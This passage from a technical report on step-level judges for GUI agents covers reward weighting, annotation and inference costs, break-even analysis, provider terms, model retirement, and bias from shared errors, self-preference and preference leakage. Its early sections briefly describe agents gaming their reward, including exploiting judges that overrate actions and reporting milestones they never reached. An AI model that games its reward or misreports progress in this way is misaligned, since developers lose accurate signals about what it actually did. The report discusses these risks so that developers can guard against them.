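The definition of a good call can cause the opposite problem. Ma and colleagues' judge approves a call only if it is both necessary and well made. When they rewarded quality alone, the agent made too many calls and had the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared. Rewarding necessity alone reduced the number of calls but may have lowered their quality. Developers should therefore watch for both rises and falls in the number of steps and tool calls per attempt. Zheng and colleagues warn that phone agents can similarly get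 stuck repeating actions that the phone executes but that achieve nothing.

Kim and colleagues point out that best-of-n selection can reveal problems with a judge before any training. A larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include an action the judge overrates. If the judge's top score keeps rising with n while the agent's success falls, training against that judge is likely to go wrong. Chen and colleagues' judge showed little sign of this on recorded screens, where raising n from five to sixteen left type match almost unchanged. But those candidates came from an agent that had never trained against the judge, and training can expose weaknesses that ordinary sampling rarely does.

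Zheng and colleagues make step rewards harder to exploit by tying them to successful attempts. A language model extracts milestones, such as "Search button clicked", from a successful attempt and updates them when the agent finds a better route. In later successful attempts, only steps that reach a milestone earn the extra reward, so unnecessary steps add nothing. The milestones also count for less as training continues, so the outcome comes to dominate the reward. However, the method recognises a milestone by comparing its text with a description of the agent's action, so an agent that writes its own descriptions could learn to report milestones it hasn't reached.

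A simpler protection is to keep the judge's share of the reward small. When Ma and colleagues trained with PPO, they gave each tool call a weight of 0.05 and the correct final answer a weight of 1. They allowed at most five searches, so even five perfect ones add up to only a quarter of the reward for a correct answer. Chen and colleagues' reward for step-level training lacks this protection because it doesn't count task completion.

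## Costs, provider terms and model retirement

A developer could skip the training and prompt a strong model to score every step. Which option is cheaper depends mainly on how many steps need scoring, because a trained judge costs a lot at the start and very little per step afterwards. The total cost is

$$C = N(c_s + c_r) + M c_a + C_{\text{train}} + K c_{\text{run}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $c_s$ the price of a score and $c_r$ the price of a rationale. People audit $M$ steps at a price of $c_a$ each, and the finished judge scores $K$ steps at a price of $c_{\text{run}}$ each. The formula leaves out engineers' salaries and the cost of running the agent to collect steps.

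### A budget for 52,000 steps

Chen and colleagues don't report what their in-house annotators cost, so the prices for human annotation below are assumptions. Model providers charge per token, with separate prices for input (the text and images a model reads) and output (the text it writes).

| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator, including overheads | $20 per hour | Assumption |
| Scoring a step | 1 minute | Assumption |
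| Writing a rationale | 2 more minutes | Assumption |
| One call to a model | 5,000 input and 500 output tokens | Assumption |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, per million tokens | $2 input, $10 output | OpenAI's price |
| Audit and test set | 2,000 steps, each scored by two people | Assumption |
| Training | 500 GPU-hours, enough for several runs | Assumption |
| One GPU | $1.19 per hour | Price used by Kim and colleagues |

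The token prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as listed in November 2026. A human score costs 33 cents, a human rationale costs 67 cents, and a call to GPT-6.2 Sol costs 1.5 cents at these token prices.

| | People do everything | People score, model explains | Model does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | $17,333 | $17,333 | $780 for both |
| Rationales | $34,667 | $780 | |
| Audit and test set | $1,333 | $1,333 | $1,333 |
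| Training | $595 | $595 | $595 |
| Total | $53,928 | $20,041 | $2,708 |

Having a model write the rationales removes most of the cost of an all-human dataset. In the mixed option, human scores account for 86% of the total cost, so there is little reason to save money on the model. Replacing GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs four times as much, would add only $2,340.

The cost of human scoring is the least certain figure. At $10 an hour and 30 seconds per step, the scores would cost $4,333. At $40 an hour and two minutes per step, they would cost $69,333. But human scoring would cost more than model scoring at any plausible wage. An annotator earning $20 an hour would have to score a step every 2.7 seconds to match the price of GPT-6.2 Sol. Model labels were already cheap in 2023, when *JudgeLM* reported spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each.

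Dropping human scores saves about $17,300 but leaves the developer with the model's less accurate labels. If three models, each priced the same as GPT-6.2 Sol, scored everything and people reviewed only the disagreements, the total cost would be about $11,000 at the 39% review rate calculated earlier.

### Human work that the number of labels hides

Developers pay for some labels that they later discard. Kim and colleagues assigned 20 tasks for each of 50 websites, or about 1,000 tasks, and discarded 15% after review, which raised the cost of each remaining task by about 18%. Each annotator handled three or four websites, so the project needed 13 to 17 people, and training them for three hours each added 39 to 51 hours.

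Besides demonstrating each task on a website, the annotators wrote a small program to check whether an attempt had succeeded. They had to revise any program that didn't count their own demonstration as a success. Project managers then reviewed all the demonstrations and programs by hand. The team also built its own recording tool, which reduced errors by letting annotators choose actions from buttons instead of typing them.

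Balancing the data can cost more than discarding bad labels. Chen and colleagues used 52,000 steps, half of them right and half wrong, but don't report how many steps their annotators scored to get that balance. If 30% of an agent's steps are wrong, annotators would have to score about 86,700 randomly chosen steps to find 26,000 wrong ones. At about 33 cents per score, that would cost $28,889, compared with $17,333 for scoring only 52,000 steps.

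### What it costs to run a judge

Kim and colleagues put the cost of a tree search with GPT-4o over the 812 tasks in WebArena at about $14,000, or $17 per task. In a tree search, the agent tries several sequences of actions and continues from the most promising. GPT-4o did all the work in this example, so the $14,000 covers more than judging.

The judge alone used an average of 81,287 input tokens and 1,953 output tokens per instance, mostly because web pages contain a lot of text. It is unclear whether an instance means one action or a set of candidate actions. The 3-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd judge is estimated to be about 10 times cheaper to run than GPT-4o-mini and 100 times cheaper than GPT-4o.

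The table applies these token counts to OpenAI's prices from September to November 2026. The prices for the two older models come from OpenAI's *Pricing*, and OpenAI also lists a price for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. The last column scales the $14,000 in proportion.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 1,000 judged instances | Tree search over 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
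| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | $223 | $14,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 / $0.60 | $13 | $840 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $728 | $45,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $182 | $11,400 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $9 | $570 |

The two published cost ratios are slightly inconsistent. GPT-4o costs about 17 times as much as GPT-4o mini for this mix of tokens, so a judge 10 times cheaper than GPT-4o mini should be about 170 times cheaper than GPT-4o. The ratios imply that the trained judge costs $1.30 to $2.20 per 1,000 instances. To achieve that, a GPU costing $1.19 an hour would have to process 12,000 to 20,000 tokens a second, so the estimate applies only to a GPU that is always busy.

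The trained judge is only four to seven times cheaper than GPT-6 Luna, but about a hundred times cheaper than GPT-6.2 Sol. These comparisons assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, but a model that reasons before answering will write more. Caching reduces the bill because providers charge less for input that a model has recently processed, and five candidate actions on one page share most of their input. GPT-6.2 Sol's cached input costs $0.10 per million tokens instead of $2.

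### When training becomes cheaper than prompting

Let $F$ be the extra fixed cost of training a judge, $c_m$ the price of one call to a prompted model and $c_j$ the cost of one call to the trained judge. Prompting costs $K c_m$ and the trained judge costs $F + K c_j$. The two are equal at

$$K^* = \frac{F}{c_m - c_j}$$

$F$ excludes the cost of the test set, because a developer needs one either way. $F$ is then $18,708 if people score the training steps and $1,375 if a model does. Based on Kim and colleagues' figures, a 3-billion-parameter judge costs at most 2.7 cents per million tokens. Doubling that rate for a 7-billion-parameter judge gives a $c_j$ of about $0.0003 for a 5,500-token call.

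| Prompted model | Price per call | Break-even, human scores | Break-even, model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.06 | 313,000 calls | 23,000 calls |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.015 | 1.3 million | 94,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00075 | 42 million | 3.1 million |

A phone agent that considers three candidates at each of 15 steps calls its judge 45 times per task. At that rate, a judge trained on human scores would pay for itself after about 28,000 tasks compared with GPT-6.2 Sol, but only after 920,000 compared with GPT-6 Luna. This assumes the judges are equally good. A cheap prompted model is no saving if it makes the agent worse, as GPT-4o-mini did with the stronger agent in Kim and colleagues' live test.

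A small operation may never reach the break-even point. Renting one GPU all month costs about $870, however much the judge is used. The same amount buys 58,000 calls to GPT-6.2 Sol or 1.2 million to GPT-6 Luna, so a developer who makes fewer calls than that each month would spend less by prompting the model or renting the GPU only when needed.

Falling prices also raise the break-even point. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* set the price of GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output from July 30, 2026. By late September, its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost about half as much. In the example, this drop raises the break-even point for a judge trained on human scores from 14 million calls to 42 million in two months.

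A trained judge also needs updating as the models it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges, combining three base models with three training methods, to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. When trained on answers from older, weaker models, all nine did worse on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers gave the best balance between performance on old and new answers.

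A judge of agent steps is subject to the same change whenever the developer upgrades the agent, although the experiment didn't involve agents. If each upgrade requires 10,000 newly scored steps with rationales and one training run of 100 GPU-hours, updating the judge costs about $3,600. Using the judge instead of GPT-6.2 Sol saves that much after 245,000 calls, so the update loses money if the developer upgrades the agent again before then.

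### How many human scores a judge can replace in testing

Model scores can replace human scores in training data and in tests, but errors in the scores matter more in tests. A judge trained on imperfect labels may still help an agent, but a biased test gives a wrong result no matter how many steps it includes.

A developer can correct the bias with a small number of human scores. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 steps. On another 500 steps that people have also scored, the judge's approval rate is five points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is 75%. In general, with the judge's scores $\tilde{s}$ on $L$ steps and both kinds of score on $n$ others, the estimate is

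$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

where $s$ is the human score. The second term removes the judge's average error, but its own precision depends on how many human scores there are.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling such corrections can save. With unlimited judge scores and the best weighting of judge and human scores, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times that of an estimate from human scores alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human scores. The share of human scores saved is therefore $\rho^2$. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, such corrections can save at most half of the human labels.

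If the judge makes mistakes on at least as many steps as the agent does, at least half of the steps it flags must be false alarms. Bad steps that the judge approves count as errors for both, so the judge's false alarms must at least equal the agent errors it catches. A judge with that many false alarms can't correlate strongly with human scores.

The next table shows the saving when a developer estimates what share of an agent's steps are right. The judge in the first two rows flags 90% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones. The last row uses GPT-5's error rates on Wu and colleagues' test set.

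| Judge | Agent's steps that are right | Judge's accuracy | Human scores saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 85% | 94% | 63% |
| Same judge, better agent | 96.2% | 95% | 35% |
| GPT-5's error rates | 85% | 67% | 7% |

Improving the agent cuts the saving almost in half, even with the same judge. With GPT-5's error rates, the developer would still need 93% of the human scores.

The theorem applies only to right-or-wrong scores and to methods that guarantee an unbiased estimate, with human scores for a random sample. Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for judges that give finer scores. A developer willing to accept some bias can save more, and the theorem sets no limit on replacing human scores in training data. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with general-knowledge questions and chatbot answers, savings above half were rare and occurred only when leading models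 judged much weaker ones.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank two agents wrongly. If it agrees with people on a share $r$ of steps, its scores can be too high or too low by as much as $1-r$. With 94% agreement, it could score one agent 6 points too high and the other 6 points too low, so the ranking is guaranteed to be right only if the agents differ by more than 12 points. The actual biases will often be smaller, but a developer can't know that without human scores for both agents.

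### Choosing which steps people score

Active selection, which uses a model to decide which steps people should score, can remove the extra cost of balancing a dataset. Suppose again that 30% of an agent's steps are wrong, and that a first version of the judge flags 90% of the wrong steps and 5% of the right ones. People could then score about 28,200 flagged steps and 23,800 unflagged ones to get 26,000 right steps and 26,000 wrong ones. That takes 52,000 human scores instead of 86,700 and saves about $11,600, although the agent has to produce about 92,500 steps.

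This form of selection favours mistakes that the judge already recognises. The first judge would miss 10% of the wrong steps in a random sample, but it misses only 4% of those in the selected data, and a new judge could learn most from these missed steps. People would review more of the difficult cases if they were sent the steps on which the judge is least certain or several models disagree. Some random steps are still needed to catch mistakes that every model marks as correct. The test set should be entirely random, because otherwise its error rates reflect how the steps were selected instead of how the agent performs.

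### Scores without labels

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) scores steps without any human or model labels. It compares a language model before and after reinforcement learning, and takes the change in how likely each action is as a measure of how good that action is.

The method follows from a common training objective, which rewards success but penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier version. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the earlier version, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty and $Q(s,a)$ the expected future reward of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, including later penalties. The best model under this objective is

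$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the situation before the model has chosen an action. Taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a) - V(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The left-hand side is the advantage of the action, and Oh and colleagues call the right-hand side the progress advantage. Suppose training raised the probability of tapping AM from 30% to 60% and lowered the probability of tapping PM from 25% to 5%. Without the constant $\beta$, AM scores log 2, or +0.69, and PM scores log 0.2, or −1.61.

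Earlier work used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, but that derivation assumes that the model's own words determine what happens next. This is true of a mathematical solution but not of an agent, which also receives unpredictable answers from users and tools. Oh and colleagues show that the ratio still gives the advantage under those conditions.

The tests covered text-based tasks such as shopping, customer service and calling software functions. In the reported results, the method chose among eight attempts better than dedicated reward models did. When the task was to find the step that caused a team of agents to fail, it did nearly as well as a method trained for that purpose.

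The proof assumes that training reaches the best possible model, which real training doesn't do. The method also needs the probabilities from both versions, so it suits open models whose developers have published a suitable earlier version. The signal is weak if the two versions are too similar, and the ratio mostly reflects general changes in style if they are too different. An action usually consists of several tokens, and for each task Oh and colleagues chose the way of combining the token scores that worked best. A developer with no labelled steps can't make that choice, so the published results may be somewhat optimistic.

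Label-free scoring also costs money to run. Running two 9-billion-parameter models on 5,500 tokens each would cost about $0.0009 per step at the rate implied by Kim and colleagues' figures, slightly more than a call to GPT-6 Luna. If the agent is the trained version, its probabilities are already available, so the cost halves. The method produces no rationales, but it could cheaply pick out steps for people to score.

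### Permission to train on a model's outputs

A provider's terms can rule out an option that would save money. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms prohibited customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its own. The terms made an exception for models mainly intended to classify or organise data, provided the customer didn't distribute or sell them. A judge that returns only a score fits that description fairly well, but one that also writes explanations is a less clear case. A developer who planned to publish the judge's weights couldn't have relied on the exception. Terms change, so a developer should save a copy of the version in force when generating the labels, and ask the provider about unclear cases.

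The same terms allowed customers to use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, but OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Developers who want to train a judge now need a model whose weights they can download. If they also use such a model to write the rationales, as She and colleagues did with Llama, they only need to check that model's licence.

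### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI is withdrawing GPT-4o in stages. When it announced the model's removal from ChatGPT, it left the API unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The API shutdowns followed separately.

| Version | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | February 17, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | January 14, 2027 |
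| GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 |

OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on October 14, 2026, three months in advance. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires faster action, and it didn't explain the shorter notice in the announcement. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

OpenAI also plans to shut down o4-mini, which graded the steps in *WebSTAR*, on October 23, 2026. GPT-5, one of the three models that checked the labels in *ToolPRMBench*, is due to shut down on December 11 of that year.

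A finished dataset remains usable after the model that labelled it is retired, but nobody can reproduce it exactly or extend it in the same way. Chen and colleagues published their prompt but don't say which version of GPT-4o they used. After January 14, other teams will have to use a different model with that prompt. Developers will also be unable to measure GPT-4o's error rates on new steps, which they need to correct the threshold of a judge trained on its scores.

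Using another model to extend the dataset can make the scores inconsistent in a way that is hard to notice. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but a replacement may be stricter or more lenient, as Shen and colleagues found when they compared GPT-5.5 with its successors. If the old labels cover phone apps and a stricter model labels websites, a judge trained on both could learn to score websites more harshly simply because the labeller changed. Datasets with human scores are less affected, because a new model changes only the explanations.

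Developers who depend on GPT-4o's labels can still measure how the labels shift when a later model replaces it. Before the shutdown, they can have GPT-4o score 500 steps that people have labelled right and 500 labelled wrong, and keep the prompts, raw answers and exact version name. At 5,000 input and 500 output tokens per step, this costs about $18. Any later model can score the same steps, and each error rate will be accurate to within about four percentage points.

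Human labellers also become unavailable. *EuroExec (2026)*, which had experts evaluate models on executives' tasks, notes that a new group of experts would give different scores, and that the benchmark becomes harder to extend as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A developer can measure how a new group differs by having it score steps that the first group already scored, and can test a new model the same way. The first group's written instructions and examples of borderline decisions can help reduce the difference. This is harder to do with a retired model whose standards nobody wrote down.

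## Circularity when one model labels, acts and evaluates

Using one model for several jobs saves money, but it also lets that model's mistakes into the training data, the agent's behaviour and the test. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the checklists on which they trained Web-Shepherd, to grade the checklists that the trained judge produced, and as one of the two agents in the live test. This overlap poses little risk to their main results, because people supplied the expert actions and programs checked whether live tasks had succeeded, but it poses more risk to other results in the paper.

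### Four loops

| Loop | Related models | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited errors | Labeller and judge | The judge learns the labeller's mistakes, and a test with the same labels counts them as correct |
| Self-preference | Labeller and agent | The labeller approves mistakes that it would have made itself |
| Preference leakage | Labeller and evaluator | The evaluator favours models trained on its own or a relative's data |
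| Shared weights | Agent and judge | The judge overlooks what the agent overlooked |

Errors that a judge inherits from its labeller are hard to see because they can raise its test score. Suppose a labeller consistently misjudges one kind of step, which makes up 10% of the data. If the same labeller labels the test set, a judge that copies it perfectly scores 100% and a judge that is always right scores 90%, so a developer who trusts this test will pick the worse judge.

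Self-preference can come from style, since a model may rate text higher when it reads like its own. When models judge agents, it can also come from shared errors. If a model misreads a switch as off and taps it, a closely related model may misread the same switch and approve the tap. In *WebSTAR*, the agent, the model that checked outcomes and the model that graded steps all came from OpenAI. The grader rejected more than half the steps, so it wasn't lenient overall, but it may still have missed the mistakes that all three models tend to make.

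Preference leakage can occur even when the evaluator is judging another model's work. A student model picks up the labeller's habits from the training data, and an evaluator with the same habits then gives the student higher scores for them.

The shared-weights loop occurs in *GUI-Shepherd*, where the judge and the agent both started as copies of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. This is practical because the model can already read screenshots and the agent's action format. But if the original model can't tell a greyed-out button from an active one, neither copy can at first. Training on the human scores corrects this in the judge only if enough of the 52,000 steps show such buttons. On recorded screens, the agent ranked its own candidate actions almost as well as the judge did. This could be because the two mostly agree, or because those screens left little room for improvement. Training a judge from another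 base model on the same scores would separate the two explanations.

### Why agreement can mislead

Developers often take agreement between two judges as a sign that both are right. How much it proves depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each judge errs on a share $e$ of steps and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong on a share

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

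When $e$ is 10%, independent judges are both wrong on 1% of steps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong, so two judges that are both wrong also agree.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Judges agree | Agreed verdicts that are wrong | One judge's errors that a disagreement reveals |
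|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

As the judges' errors become more correlated, the judges agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. At a correlation of 0.5, a developer who sends only disagreements to human reviewers would pay for half as many reviews as with uncorrelated errors and find half as many of each judge's errors.

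The formula also applies to an agent and its judge. Suppose the agent gets 10% of its steps wrong and the judge misjudges 10% of all steps. If their errors are independent, the judge approves 10% of the wrong steps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it approves 55% of the wrong steps and rejects only 5% of the right ones. The judge's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the correlation.

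Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. When a developer averages the scores of $n$ judges whose errors all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the average is as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than two.

Some correlation has nothing to do with how developers built the models, because hard questions defeat many models at once. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to measure what remains after allowing for difficulty. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology. For models $i$ and $j$ on $T$ questions, their index is

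$$\text{BEI}(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,\big(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}\big)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if a model gets the question wrong, $p$ is its expected chance of error on a question of that difficulty, and $a_t$ is the share of the other models that answer correctly. Suppose two models both fail a question that 90% of the others get right, and each had a 10% chance of failing. This adds 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89, to the sum. If both fail a question that only 20% get right, and each had an 80% chance of failing, it adds 0.07. A second index counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer.

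Related models shared errors, as expected, but so did models of the same generation from competing companies. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-pro formed one group, and Claude 3.5 was close to GPT-4o. Choosing an evaluator from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Kuai and colleagues then used three of the models to judge all the models' answers to other questions. The more errors a judge shared with a model, the smaller the share of that model's approved answers that were correct (rank correlations of about 0.5). This share also falls when a model answers badly, so it does not measure favouritism alone. On a second test, in mathematics, the result depends on how strongly the index weights easy questions. The correlation was 0.44 with the chosen weighting and 0.03 with none.

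Correcting for shared errors barely helped the panel of three judges. A majority vote was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also correcting for shared errors raised it to 88.2%. With a small panel, a developer gains more from measuring each judge's accuracy on human-scored steps than from estimating how the judges' errors are related.

### How strong self-preference is

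A model that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. To separate the two, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, counted how often each of 20 models picked its own answer from pairs of roughly equal quality, and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that didn't include the model's own answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and some that easily recognised large differences in quality still strongly favoured their own answers. Asking models to judge several aspects of an answer separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

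This method has its own circularity, because grades from GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro determined which answers counted as equally good. Two answers were equal if their average grades differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale, but the two models' grades for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, so some "equal" pairs must contain a better answer. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, people agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time, which suggests the method is usable but noisy.

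Another recent study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), found little or no self-preference when GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, judged its own summaries of 200 news articles. In one set-up, it gave its summaries a win rate of 55.1%, and three other judges gave them 55.3%. The gap was at most 1.5 points in all four set-ups, while ordinary disagreement between a judge and the others reached 15.5 points.

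The summaries in that comparison were all about the same length. Before the researchers equalised the lengths, the longer summary had won 74% of decided comparisons. Some apparent self-preference in other work may therefore arise because models that write long answers also prefer them. Zarei and colleagues stress that they tested only one model on its own output and could have missed a small effect.

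*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports that Gemma, Llama and Qwen models showed only minor bias toward their own family when judging comments on short stories, including some by smaller models from the same families.

The bias depends on the judge, the task and the available alternatives, so these results don't support a single correction for all models. A developer has to measure the bias on the steps that the labeller will score.

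### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how far an evaluator favours models trained on its own data. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They used versions that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, to avoid habits picked up from other chatbots. The fine-tuned models then answered questions from two chatbot tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three models that had written the training answers compared the responses in pairs.

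Let $WR(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for a pair of models is

$$PLS(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{WR(i,i) - AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right]$$

$$AVG(i,j) = \frac{WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above the average of 50%. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above that student's average, the score is 20%. The score is 0 if the judges agree completely about the two students.

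| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In the balanced case, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other student's teacher does, so the choice of judge can reverse a ranking.

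All the large scores involve Gemini. The formula only compares judges with each other, so the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that either judge is unbiased. If both prefer the same style, each will favour the other's student as much as its own, and the score will be zero even if people would rank the students differently.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the evaluator and the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

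| Who judged | Score |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the data | 23.6% |
| The teacher of the model that wrote the data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series, such as GPT-4-turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| An older model from the same company, such as GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.8% |

The second row is the biggest problem for anyone who trains on public datasets. Training passed preferences from the judge to a student, and then from that student to another, so an evaluator can be related to a dataset that the evaluator's maker never worked on.

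How the student learns matters as much. Fine-tuning on the labeller's answers gave a leakage score of 23.6%. The score was 5.2% when the student wrote pairs of answers, the labeller only chose the better one, and the student trained on those choices with DPO. For step-level judges, this suggests that rationales cause more leakage than scores, because a judge learns to write rationales by imitation. Asking GPT-4o to grade the trained judge's explanations is therefore especially risky if GPT-4o wrote the training rationales.

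The smallest students in each of three model families had the highest leakage scores, which is a concern because step-level judges are often small. More synthetic training data also raised the score. The researchers mixed synthetic data with other data in shares from 10% to 70% and found leakage at every share they tested.

The leakage came largely from surface features. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style lowered one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges were right only 41% to 53% of the time when Li and colleagues showed them single answers and asked whether their own students had written them. A small classifier told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. Asking a model whether it recognises a related model's answers is therefore a poor test for leakage.

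None of these experiments involved agents. A tap at given coordinates has no prose style, so leakage should be weaker when the evaluator's input is only screens and actions, and stronger when it also includes the agent's thoughts. This is still an inference, though it fits the finding that mathematical questions showed the least leakage.

On pairs that people had judged, GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student models' answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the alternatives. Telling it to avoid this bias didn't help: the gap was 18.3 points with debiasing instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap to 15.6 points, and adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

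### Web-Shepherd's checklists and rejected actions

GPT-4o graded checklists from several models on a scale from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues report these averages:

| Who wrote the checklist | Grade from GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Early version of the judge | 2.97 |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 3.86 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.14 |
| GPT-4o | 4.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 4.18 |
| 8B model trained only to write checklists | 4.21 |

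The 8B model in the last row was trained on GPT-4o's checklists and got the highest grade, which is what preference leakage would produce. But GPT-4o rated Qwen's checklists slightly above its own and gave clearly lower grades to two other models trained on its output, so any bias was too weak to override large differences in quality. Bias could still explain the 8B model's 0.03-point lead over Qwen, so human grades are needed to test whether the specialised model writes the best checklists. GPT-4o also had a reference checklist for each task while grading, and Kim and colleagues don't say who wrote those references. If GPT-4o did, the grades partly measure resemblance to GPT-4o's own checklists.

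Another overlap is that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B supplied rejected actions for both the training data and the test set. The other rejected actions came from a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B in the training data and from Qwen-2.5-VL-72B in the test set.

The judge could have learned the style of those models instead of the difference between good and bad actions. This is an inference that Kim and colleagues did not test. The thoughts that accompany the actions could reveal that style, and Li and colleagues' classifier shows that a small model can learn to recognise a style. Each test item contains one expert action and four from models, so the judge could get a perfect score just by recognising which four came from models.

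The judge helped GPT-4o-mini in the live test, but it had seen that model's mistakes in training, so the result isn't conclusive evidence that its skill transfers to other models. GPT-4o is a better test because it supplied none of the rejected actions, and the judge helped it too. Part of the judge's skill therefore seems to transfer to a new model, although GPT-4o is closely related to GPT-4o-mini.

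A direct test would be to rewrite every thought in the test set with one unrelated model, so that the expert's action no longer stands out by style, and measure how far the judge's accuracy falls. Adding wrong actions from a model that supplied none of the training data would show whether the judge detects mistakes or only recognises familiar sources.

### When the agent is better than the labeller

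Many datasets still contain GPT-4o's labels, although current agents are far more capable than GPT-4o. A weaker labeller can reject good steps that it can't recognise as correct. Suppose an agent sets an alarm by typing the request into the phone's search bar, and the labeller hasn't learned that this works. The labeller marks the step as wrong, the judge learns to do the same, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to go back to the slower route through the Clock app. Developers may not notice this change, because the success rate may hardly move.

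A weaker labeller can also approve mistakes that are too subtle for it to detect. Stronger agents make fewer crude errors, so their remaining errors are more likely to be ones the labeller misses. Its accuracy measured on a weaker agent's steps will then be too high an estimate for a stronger agent's.

A judge can outperform the model that helped write its training data if the scores come from another source. Web-Shepherd learned from checklists that GPT-4o wrote and correct actions that human experts chose. It ranked the correct actions first far more often than GPT-4o did. OS-Oracle's judge also outperformed GPT-4o, which wrote the judge's training rationales but didn't decide which actions were wrong.

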